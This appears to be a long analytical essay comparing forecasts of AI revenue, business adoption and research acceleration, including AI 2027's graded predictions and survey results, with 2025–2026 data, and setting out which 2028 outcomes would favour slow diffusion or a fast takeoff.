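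In its prospectus Anthropic offers a larger yardstick, the more than $40 trillion of economic value that it estimates knowledge workers produce each year. The two developers' revenue is about 0.3% of that. Lorica objects that the $40 trillion is not money available to AI companies, and the objection also limits what the percentage can show about use. Revenue as a share of the value of knowledge work depends on how much of the work AI does and on how cheaply it does it:

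revenue share = share of work done by AI × (price of AI ÷ cost of the same work done by people)

If AI costs a tenth as much as a person for the same work, a revenue share of 0.3% means that it does about 3% of knowledge work. If it costs a hundredth as much, it does about 30%. The surveys of workers report nothing close to 30%, but the calculation shows that AI could do a large part of the economy's work while its developers earned less than telephone companies do.

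## How earlier forecasts of revenue and adoption have fared

Several forecasters predicted AI revenue early enough that their figures can be checked now. Most guessed too low, including people who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years. Their forecasts of AI's abilities, and of how much AI would speed up AI research, have a more mixed record. Narayanan and Kapoor gave few dates or figures, so their forecast is harder to score.

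### The 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. For each figure, the group estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. In the scenario, for example, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication. The group put the pace for valuations at 44%.

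Overall, the group found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. This result depends on how the group weighted the predictions. It combined them within categories first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and the group did not want one subject to dominate.

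Revenue was the main exception. The scenario projected that the leading company would have $18 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The forecast for the length of programming task that AI can complete was harder to grade. That length grew slightly faster than in a typical run of the forecasters' model, but at two thirds of the pace in their published chart, which contained an error.

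The lowest grade, 17%, was for uplift, the group's term for how much AI speeds up the work of the people who develop it. In comments on an article in Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, Kokotajlo and Lifland call this grade harsh. They had overestimated uplift when they wrote the scenario. A later randomized trial found that programmers took longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, so the group lowered its estimate of the starting point. By the end of 2025, uplift had only reached the level the group had originally assumed for the beginning of the year. Growth from the corrected starting point was close to what the group expected, which is a fair defence of its estimate of the trend, but a lower starting point still delays everything in the scenario that depends on faster research.

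### The scenario's figures for 2026

In the February grading, the group also listed what to watch for in 2026. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation. The $35 billion that OpenBrain earns in late 2026 is compatible with the $55 billion figure if the $35 billion is revenue for the whole year, because steady percentage growth in annualized revenue from $18 billion to $55 billion would produce about $33 billion over the year.

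The valuations below come from *AI*, a late-November newsletter post by Parekh (2026), and the OpenAI revenue data come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

| | *AI 2027*, end of 2026 | Anthropic, autumn 2026 | OpenAI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | $55 billion | $81 billion | about $50 billion |
| Valuation | $2.5 trillion | about $1.2 trillion | about $1.25 trillion |
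| Valuation divided by revenue | 45 | 15 | 25 |

Anthropic passed $55 billion around June, about six months earlier than forecast. Net accounting would make little difference to this result, since it would lower the company's $81 billion to perhaps $73 billion.

However, the prediction is easier to meet because OpenBrain stands for whichever company is in front. The group used OpenAI to grade the predictions for 2025, and Anthropic is the natural choice for 2026. If the scenario had named OpenAI, its revenue forecast would probably end the year slightly too high under OpenAI's usual accounting and too low under Anthropic's method.

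Valuations are much further from the scenario. In the spring of 2026, Lifland thought they were about on trend, because the scenario valued OpenBrain, its leading company, at $1 trillion in April and Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a $900 billion valuation. But OpenBrain reaches $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion by December (the authors' statements differ), and no specialist AI developer has reached even $1.5 trillion. Investors now pay far less for each dollar of revenue than the scenario implied. They may expect growth to slow, or doubt that developers can keep much of what they earn.

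SpaceX would meet the valuation target if it counted as an AI company. *'Cleared for Takeoff' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes SpaceX's June listing as the first multi-trillion-dollar AI listing. But that valuation also covers rockets and satellites, so it is a poor match for OpenBrain's.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

*AI 2027* forecast 2025 revenue more accurately than most respondents to a survey by AI Digest, a project that tracks AI progress. The survey collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people at the end of 2024. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the respondents as mostly junior. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, so they don't represent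 AI researchers in general, but they were probably more optimistic about rapid progress than almost any other group.

They still underestimated revenue by nearly half. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

An outdated starting figure explains part of the miss. The survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, when the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times from the figure in the survey, and actual growth was about 4.8 times. The error therefore splits into two factors:

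30.4 / 16 ≈ (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.8 / 3.4) ≈ 1.4 × 1.4

About half of the miss came from the old baseline and half from underestimating growth. Some respondents may also have confused annualized revenue with the year's total sales, but Epoch AI doubts this mattered much, because most would have multiplied the figure the survey gave them.

The same people forecast AI's abilities more accurately. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on Cybench, a test of computer security skills (62% forecast, 82% actual). They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks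 as those who expected them later.

AI Digest is running the survey again for 2026. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, had predicted $17 billion for 2025. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra published a median forecast of $110 billion for the same three companies for December 2026, from a base of $30.5 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Cotra called this roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is 3.6 times the base.

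The latest revenue figures for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to $131 billion, before counting xAI. That total is well within Cotra's range and, once again, above the median forecast. The forecast will be judged on December's revenue, but the total would have to fall by 16% to drop below the median. Repeating 2025's growth would have given about $146 billion, so a simple extrapolation would probably have come closer than Cotra's more cautious estimate.

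Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and by August 2026 had grown 3.5-fold since the start of the year. Caution about growth is normally sensible because, as You and Bye (2026) point out in *An update on AI’s most important number*, technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year. But forecasts based on the history of other companies would have been too low in all three years.

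### When Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Extrapolation also did reasonably well, though not perfectly, on the narrower question of when Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's. In early 2026 Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to each company's annualized revenue since it had reached $1 billion. Anthropic's was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. The curves were projected to cross in August 2026 at roughly $43 billion, with a 90% interval for the date of February 2026 to April 2027.

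Anthropic appears to have moved ahead of OpenAI by early April. Peers, in *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, compared Anthropic's newly announced $30 billion with the $2 billion a month that OpenAI had reported a week earlier, which is about $24 billion a year. The crossover came about four months before Epoch AI's central date, though within its interval, and at much lower revenue than projected.

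Both curves had fitted the earlier data almost perfectly, but OpenAI then grew more slowly than its curve and Anthropic grew faster. Epoch AI had also tried a version in which Anthropic's growth slowed after July 2025 to sevenfold a year. It fitted the past better but put the crossover in December, eight months too late. Anthropic's own reported plans were further off. The company expected to grow fourfold or less in 2026, but it grew ninefold in ten months.

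The exact date when Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's depends on the accounting method. OpenAI's September revenue was about 40% higher under Anthropic's gross method. If the same was true in April, OpenAI was still slightly ahead on the day of Anthropic's announcement, at about $34 billion. At the rate Anthropic was growing, it would have closed that gap within a few weeks.

### Revenue and the pace of AI research

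In the comments at Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo argues that developers' revenue matters because it is "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities". That is partly true, since few customers would pay so much for useless models. One reader there objected that *AI 2027* tells two stories, a continuation of existing trends until early 2027 and then a sudden leap. Revenue up to the end of 2026 tests only the first story. The leap depends on AI speeding up AI research, often with models that OpenBrain doesn't sell.

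The revenue should only modestly raise the estimate of a forecaster who had given the whole scenario a 10% chance. As an illustration, if revenue as high as today's were twice as likely when the scenario is right as when it is wrong, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 2:9, and the probability from 10% to 18%.

The capability measures that lagged in 2025 started to catch up in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April coding agents had improved faster than the scenario's writers expected. In January, Cotra had predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time on programming tasks that take a person 24 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that this prediction already looked too conservative by early March.

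In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of its pace, with 75% as a central figure. The increase from 65% is partly hard to interpret because they had dropped some older predictions, including the SWE-bench one, which had been a clear miss. Uplift still lagged well behind the other measures. The worst prediction was about how prominent AI would become as a public concern. The scenario also had China concentrating its AI work in a single national effort, which had not happened.

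The August update also used revenue to forecast when AI would automate coding. It found that the leading developer's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. It warned that revenue also depends on other things, such as how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers. A company can therefore raise revenue quickly by moving computers from research to serving customers, which could slow its research.

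The assessment of how much AI speeds up research may have changed completely in November. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was then making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from their model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4%.

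Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment also covers only one company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless concludes from it that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

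If METR is right, AI's effect on research no longer lags behind the scenario. That change would not have been visible in revenue, because Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in August and September, shortly before METR's October assessment of how fast the company's research was moving. For most of the period since April 2025, revenue matched or exceeded the scenario while AI's effect on research was far behind it, so the two can move separately.

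### What Narayanan and Kapoor got right and wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor's main forecast is that AI's large economic effects will take decades, which nobody can check after 20 months. Their essay gives no yearly path for revenue or business adoption to compare with the $55 billion, so they can't record a miss like the AI Futures Project's or claim an equally precise success. But their argument has short-run implications that the evidence in earlier sections can test.

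Some forecasters expected AI use to spread gradually even if AI's abilities advanced quickly. So far it has, according to both the Census Bureau's survey of businesses and estimates of work hours involving AI. Neither measure jumped when much better coding agents appeared.

This supports their side less than it appears to, because the joint statement of November 2025 shows that their opponents expected much the same. The Second Thoughts article similarly argued that the two views do not diverge much before strong AGI arrives. Lifland replied that some evidence should appear earlier but would need careful interpretation. Slow business adoption in 2026 would have counted heavily against a forecast that AI would take over most office work that year, but neither side made that forecast.

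The rise is also only slow compared with the fast scenario. If the log-odds of business adoption keep rising by 0.5 a year towards a ceiling of 100%, the share of businesses using AI will go from 25% to 90% in less than seven years. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades will be right only if adoption slows down or the economic effects arrive long after adoption, as they did with electricity.

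They have a better case on that second possibility. Few executives or employees surveyed so far have said that AI transformed their organisation. One would expect this if firms have to reorganise before they gain much, but also in the first years of a fast transition. The same answers in 2028 would therefore be much stronger evidence for their view.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that capable models take a long time to become useful products has held up poorly in software. Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025, after its use had grown more than tenfold in three months, and over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. Programmers can often test an AI's work within minutes and undo its mistakes, which makes AI unusually easy to adopt in software. The argument fits medical offices better, because secretaries there use AI far less than their tasks would suggest.

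Revenue is the hardest outcome to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though they never forecast it. The Second Thoughts article offers one way to reconcile the two. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $60 billion in annualized revenue, which was extremely high for such a young technology but low for models as capable as the benchmarks suggested. The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could explain the gap. Lifland gives such obstacles less weight and thinks the revenue trend suggests that many businesses are integrating AI quickly.

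Anthropic's accounts support only part of Lifland's interpretation. The large customers behind most of its growth have integrated AI very quickly, but they are a tiny share of all businesses, and many use it to write software.

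## Which curves through 2028 would fit which forecast

Slow and fast forecasts imply clearly different values for some measures of AI use at the end of 2028, but for other measures the plausible ranges overlap so much that the result will do little to show which forecast is right. The projections here are simple extrapolations from the latest data, and no company or agency has published them.

In a fast scenario, as defined here, AI assists with or has taken over about a quarter of American work hours by the end of 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figures for that date, so the range for slow diffusion covers any outcome consistent with AI's large economic effects still being decades away.

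The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects a later takeoff (the climb from fully automated coding to superintelligence) than the scenario describes. Its February 2026 grading of the scenario calculated that the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if events kept moving at 65% of the scenario's pace. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. On that timetable, the takeoff would be about a quarter complete at the end of 2028. The scenario reaches the same stage in the spring of 2027, when OpenBrain's customers have noticed very little. A takeoff on the later schedule could therefore look like slow diffusion until 2029.

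### Business adoption

The Census Bureau asked businesses the same question about AI in 24 surveys between November 2025 and October 2026. Kent Applied lists all 24. The first two rows below are logistic curves fitted to all the results. The others start from October's 24.6% and assume a ceiling of 100%. The third row's pace comes from the Bureau's older, narrower question, which may not be a good guide to the new one.

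| Assumption | Rise in log-odds per year | Businesses using AI at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to all 24 surveys, ceiling of 50% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Fit to all 24 surveys, ceiling of 100% | 0.50 | 49% |
| Pace of the year to September 2025 | 0.56 | 53% |
| Pace since mid-April 2026 | 0.61 | 56% |
| Norway's pace in its latest year | 0.80 | 66% |

The two fitted curves are almost identical for early October, at 23.8% and 23.9%, but are nine points apart by the end of 2028. Random survey error could move the second curve about three points either way. Both curves run slightly below the newest figures because adoption has been speeding up.

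Projections like these can change quickly. Fitting the same curves in mid-April, using the first 12 surveys, would have given 36% and 41%. Less than six months of new data raised those results by about four and eight points.

The employment-weighted rate was about 34% in October. Growth of 0.5 a year in log-odds would raise it to 61%. It could well rise faster, because large employers have been adopting AI more quickly than small ones. In the figures Willison charted, adoption among firms with at least 250 employees grew by nearly 0.7 a year. If the employment-weighted rate grew that fast, it would reach about 70%.

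### Revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI together have about $131 billion in annualized revenue. The next table is based on the assumptions that the end of 2028 is two years away and that American GDP will be about $35 trillion by then.

| Growth per year | Combined annualized revenue, end of 2028 | As a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $295 billion | 0.8% |
| 2 times | $520 billion | 1.5% |
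| 3 times | $1.2 trillion | 3.4% |

All three rates would be slower than recent growth, since combined revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew about 4.5-fold in roughly the first ten months of 2026. If it quadrupled annually for another two years, it would reach $2.1 trillion, about 6% of GDP. The starting figure is uncertain, because the gross figure for OpenAI that Mills traced was $20 billion higher than the one usually used for the company. Using the gross figure would raise every result in the table by about 15%.

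Anthropic's own projection implies growth that falls between the first and second rows. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026) cites two people familiar with the company's finances who say it expects revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. Anthropic will probably finish 2026 with about $54 billion in revenue. For Anthropic to earn $195 billion in 2028, its run-rate revenue would have to grow about 1.75-fold a year and reach around $255 billion by the end of 2028.

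Anthropic made that projection when it was smaller. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes noted that July's run rate was a third of the 2028 figure and thought the company was probably on track. By the end of October, the run rate was above 40% of that figure.

Goldman Sachs analysts forecast about $685 billion in revenue for Anthropic by 2030, including $586 billion from business customers, according to *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). If revenue grew by the same percentage each year from $54 billion in 2026 to $685 billion in 2030, it would reach about $192 billion in 2028, close to Anthropic's own forecast for that year. Goldman assumes that the growth Anthropic expects will continue for two more years, so the two forecasts agree closely, although Stanciuc describes Goldman's as well ahead of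 Anthropic's.

Goldman was also helping to sell Anthropic's shares, which gave it a reason for optimism. In June, PitchBook had forecast that Anthropic's 2030 revenue would be $400 billion to $500 billion in its most optimistic case and $150 billion to $200 billion in its most pessimistic one. Anthropic expects to reach $200 billion in 2028.

OpenAI's projection is harder to use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) reports the $105 billion figure from unverified documents that don't define it. If it is annualized revenue at the end of 2027, OpenAI has to double its revenue in about a year. If it is total revenue for 2027, annualized revenue would have to reach about $190 billion that December, nearly four times its current level. The first reading is more plausible because OpenAI's revenue has been flat for two months.

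On that reading, OpenAI would end 2028 at about $160 billion if it grew another 1.5 times that year. Adding Anthropic's $255 billion gives a little over $410 billion, or growth of just under 1.8 times a year. The companies' own plans therefore fall between the first two rows of the table, and no figure they are known to have given investors comes near $1.2 trillion.

Public forecasting platforms offer little further evidence on revenue. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025) gave an 82.5% chance that one of the three would reach that mark in 2027, but only two people had made forecasts. Anthropic's run-rate revenue would have to grow by roughly 40% over 2027 to reach it, which is less than the growth shown in its accounts for the third quarter alone.

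### The ranges that fit each forecast

A result in the last column would fit both forecasts. A higher result would be evidence against slow diffusion, and a lower one would be evidence against AI being central to the economy by the end of 2028.

| Measure | Now | Fits slow diffusion | Fits a fast scenario | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI | 25% | up to 65% | 40% or more | 40% to 65% |
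| The same, employment-weighted | about 34% | up to 75% | 55% or more | 55% to 75% |
| US work hours involving generative AI | 6.3% | up to 20% | 15% or more | 15% to 20% |
| Paying ChatGPT users | 100 million | up to 400 million | 150 million or more | 150 million to 400 million |
| Combined annualized revenue | $131 billion | up to $520 billion | $300 billion or more | $300 billion to $520 billion |
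| Business revenue outside software | roughly $50 billion | up to $200 billion | $150 billion or more | $150 billion to $200 billion |

**Business adoption.** The upper limits for slow diffusion assume that American firms match Norway's pace for more than two years, which would bring the two rates to about 66% and 76%. Even these levels would not directly contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, since a firm that uses AI only for emails counts as a user. But adoption that wide and fast would mean that the obstacles they describe delayed few firms in starting to use AI.

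The lower limits for a fast scenario depend on how heavily the adopting firms would have to use AI. If they employed 55% of workers, AI would have to be involved in 45% of those firms' work hours to reach a quarter of all hours. That is a high share to reach in two years, and a lower adoption rate would require an even higher one. The 40% limit for the unweighted rate is looser, because AI could transform large employers even if most small shops and builders did not use it.

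The limits in the table apply only to the Census Bureau's survey, so they can't be used to judge results from other surveys. The survey of executives in Allen's Federal Reserve note, for example, put employment-weighted adoption at 78% in November 2025, which is already above the slow range.

If the share of work hours involving generative AI keeps growing at the recent pace in the FRED Blog's figures, it will be about 13% at the end of 2028, clearly within the slow range. To reach 20% by then, its log-odds would have to grow by 0.5 a year instead of the recent 0.3. This could still fit slow diffusion if most of the extra use came from people getting help with their existing tasks.

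The fast scenario's lower limit is 15% rather than 25% because the survey counts only the time people spend actively using AI. A reading of 15% could fit with AI assisting in a quarter of all work if unattended agents did the equivalent of another ten percentage points. With a lower reading, reaching a quarter would require agents to do most of the AI-assisted work on their own.

**Paying users.** The number of ChatGPT subscribers is a poor test of either forecast. At its 2026 pace, it would roughly double each year and reach about 400 million. That many people could pay for a chatbot, as they pay for films and music, without their employers changing anything. AI could also spread quickly without adding subscribers, because firms can pay for agents by usage. Still, it would be strange for AI to take over a large part of office work while the number of subscribers grew by less than half.

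**Combined revenue.** If combined revenue were below $300 billion, it would have multiplied by less than about 1.5 a year on average. For that to happen, the number of customers and the work each gave to AI would have to grow slowly, or prices would have to fall very fast. Falling prices are a real possibility. Rolfes cites July data from Vercel, a web software company, whose use of AI models rose by 59% in tokens while its spending rose by only 37%, because the average price fell by 13.6%. The highest revenue that would still fit slow diffusion depends on how much programmers alone could spend, which may be around half a trillion dollars.

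**Business revenue outside software.** Today's figure is the least certain in the table. It adds half of Anthropic's revenue to half of the roughly $20 billion that OpenAI earns from businesses, and the true figure could easily be $30 billion or $70 billion.

What employers currently pay sets the limit for a fast scenario. In the survey behind the FRED figures, 39.2% of workers used generative AI for work in a given week, and AI was involved in 6.3% of all work hours, or about 16% of the typical user's hours. Employers pay Anthropic up to $900 a year for an employee who does not use its coding agent. At that rate, AI assistance for all of a full-time worker's hours would cost about $5,600 a year ($900 divided by 16%). A quarter of American work hours is equivalent to about 40 million full-time workers, so AI assistance for those hours would cost about $225 billion a year, or $150 billion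 if prices fell by a third.

This estimate is crude, because rival developers would receive part of the money and customers abroad would add to it. Revenue of up to about $200 billion would be consistent with slow diffusion. That is slightly more than the current annual revenue of Amazon's cloud division, which took about twenty years to build and which firms adopted without any abrupt change in economic growth. If AI revenue outside software reached the same size by 2028, it would be hard to argue that organisations were adopting AI at the usual speed.

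If recent trends continued through 2028, adoption rates would land in the shared ranges, subscriber numbers near the top of their range, and work hours in the slow range. Combined revenue has recently been too volatile to say where it would land. Most forecasts of AI's effects around 2028 also point towards slow diffusion.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025; Narayanan is a coauthor) reports a median forecast from 339 experts that AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. The panel's median for 2027 was 8%, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a small play-money prediction market on the same question. Growth at a constant percentage rate between the two forecasts gives 10% to 11% in 2028. The panel's forecast of 4% for 2025 was probably too low, because the survey had already found 4.1% in late 2024. The market's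 traders gave roughly a one in ten chance that the 2027 figure would be 25% or more.

Executives expected something similar in late 2025, when Yotzov and colleagues collected their forecasts for the period to late 2028. On average across the four countries, executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. If an hour with AI yields 25% more than an hour without it, workers would need to use AI in another 5% or 6% of their hours to raise productivity by 1.4%, which would bring the total to about 10%. The agreement with the expert panel is partly luck, because the 25% is uncertain.

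Forecasts for the whole economy are no more dramatic. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* forecasts American employment 1% higher in 2027 and 0.5% lower by 2030, followed by a fall of 4% by 2035. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues predicted annual GDP growth of 2.5% when they were not asked to assume a particular rate of AI progress. All these forecasts predate METR's finding of faster AI research at Anthropic, and forecasters have a record of underestimating AI revenue.

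### A takeoff that customers cannot see

Low adoption in 2028 might not refute the fast scenario. In *AI 2027*, the decisive changes happen inside OpenBrain and don't depend on banks or hospitals changing how they work. If METR is right about Anthropic, changes of this kind may already have begun in a year when fewer than a third of American businesses used AI.

The objection is correct that anyone who predicts AI will be central to the economy by the end of 2028 is mistaken if it assists with 10% of work by then. But the same result wouldn't refute a prediction that a takeoff will begin by that date, because the economic effects come after a takeoff begins.

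That makes the second prediction harder to test, but outsiders can observe the cost of the enormous computing power that automated research needs. Developers pay for much of it with revenue. Anthropic spent about 58 cents of every dollar of third-quarter revenue on computing. Goldman forecasts that in 2030 the company will spend nearly $400 billion of its $685 billion in revenue on computing, which is the same share. Rolfes argues that if Anthropic's revenue fell below its current path, the company could not afford the extra computing power it needs to enter bigger markets.

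OpenAI's autumn shows how a pause in revenue growth can affect funding. Landymore reports that the company was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target. OpenAI projects that it will use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, so it depends on investors' confidence more than Anthropic does. Investors may also be hesitating because of OpenAI's losses, which were large before its growth stopped.

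Money from investors can replace revenue for a while. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, enough to pay for two years of computing at the third quarter's rate. But its purchase commitments rise steeply, so the same money would cover only about 14 months of the payments due from October 2026. A developer could also shift computers from customers to its researchers. Revenue would then fall just as research sped up, which would make it a misleading sign during the switch.

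Weak revenue would therefore be more likely to delay a takeoff than to rule one out. The AI Futures Project moved its projected takeoff back by between six months and a year when it allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which gives an idea of the size of the effect. A worse shortage of money would presumably delay the takeoff further.

A second limit on the objection is that OpenBrain's customers wait only about six months, from January to July 2027, before they can buy a model that outperforms the company's typical employee. A real developer might hold a model back longer for security or safety, but it would give up income it badly needs. A claim in 2030 that a takeoff had been under way since 2028, with research many times faster and nothing unusual for sale, would no longer resemble the scenario.

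### Half a trillion dollars from programmers

The opposite objection is that very high revenue could still be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. The heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent cost their employers perhaps $1,400 a month each, or about $17,000 a year. If the world has around 30 million programmers and all of them came to use AI that heavily, their employers would spend about $500 billion a year. Combined revenue could therefore double in 2027 and again in 2028 with little added spending on AI in other occupations.

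Programming would then have changed completely, while other work might have changed very little. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that programming is unusually easy to automate, but they would still have to explain why cheap software did not transform the firms that bought it. They would presumably answer that those firms had not yet reorganised to use it, just as factories took time to reorganise around electric motors.

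Some evidence suggests that spending on AI has already spread beyond software companies. *Anthropic's $2tn IPO bet divides analysts* (Mawson, 2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the 12 months to September. But at a company that may employ 50,000 people, $100,000 a year pays for about six heavy users of the coding agent or 110 chatbot users. Car makers and banks also employ programmers, so a customer outside the software industry may be buying AI to write software.

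Tabarrok also notes that in every sector except information, which includes software and publishing, at least 92% of businesses reported that AI had not changed their total employment. PitchBook warned in June that if demand for coding levelled off, Anthropic's revenue base could narrow before it diversified.

AI developers could settle much of this by publishing revenue by type of work. Without those figures, the best substitutes are the average amount employers pay for AI per employee who doesn't program, and the growth of general office agents such as Claude Cowork. Employers now pay $75 a month for an ordinary Claude user. If that rose to several hundred dollars, office workers would almost certainly be handing whole tasks to AI.

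### How far each result should change a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change someone's mind about a claim. Their new odds are their earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader starts with a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) that AI will assist with, or have taken over, a quarter of American work hours by the end of 2030. That deadline is two years later than the one for the fast scenario in the table of ranges, so the results for 2028 are evidence about the claim rather than part of its definition. The likelihoods below are judgements, and others would choose different ones.

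| Result at the end of 2028 | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Reader's probability if it happens | Reader's probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% of businesses use AI | 70% | 50% | 32% | 17% |
| Combined revenue is at least $520 billion | 60% | 20% | 50% | 14% |
| Business revenue outside software is at least $200 billion | 50% | 10% | 63% | 16% |
| AI is involved in at least 20% of work hours | 50% | 5% | 77% | 15% |

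For the first row, the likelihood ratio is 70/50, or 1.4. Multiplying the odds of 1/3 by 1.4 gives 0.47, which is a probability of 32%. The reader would learn very little if business adoption doubled from its current level, because it would probably come close to doubling under either forecast. The result for work hours has a ratio of 10, which raises the probability to 77% from the same starting odds.

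Disappointing results lower the probability by about ten points at most. The likelihoods allow for a takeoff that has not yet reached customers, so the table gives only a 50% chance of seeing 20% of work hours in 2028 even if the claim is true. Someone who thought such a takeoff more likely would lower that 50%. Both high and low readings would then have to change their estimate less, unless they also thought a high reading less likely under slow diffusion.

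Multiplying all four ratios together would be a mistake, because the results tend to occur together. Treating the two revenue results as independent would give a ratio of 3 × 5 = 15 and a probability of 83%. But if business revenue outside software reached $200 billion, total revenue would very probably pass $520 billion too. If the chance of both happening is 45% when the claim is true and 8% when it is false, the ratio is 5.6 and the probability is 65%, barely more than the third row gives on its own.

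By the same numbers, a boom limited to programming would be weak evidence for the claim. The chance that combined revenue reaches $520 billion while business revenue outside software stays below $200 billion is 60% − 45% = 15% if the claim is true, and 20% − 8% = 12% if it is false. The ratio is 1.25, so a reader who saw developers quadruple their revenue in two years, and knew that nearly all the growth came from software, should raise their probability only from 25% to 29%.
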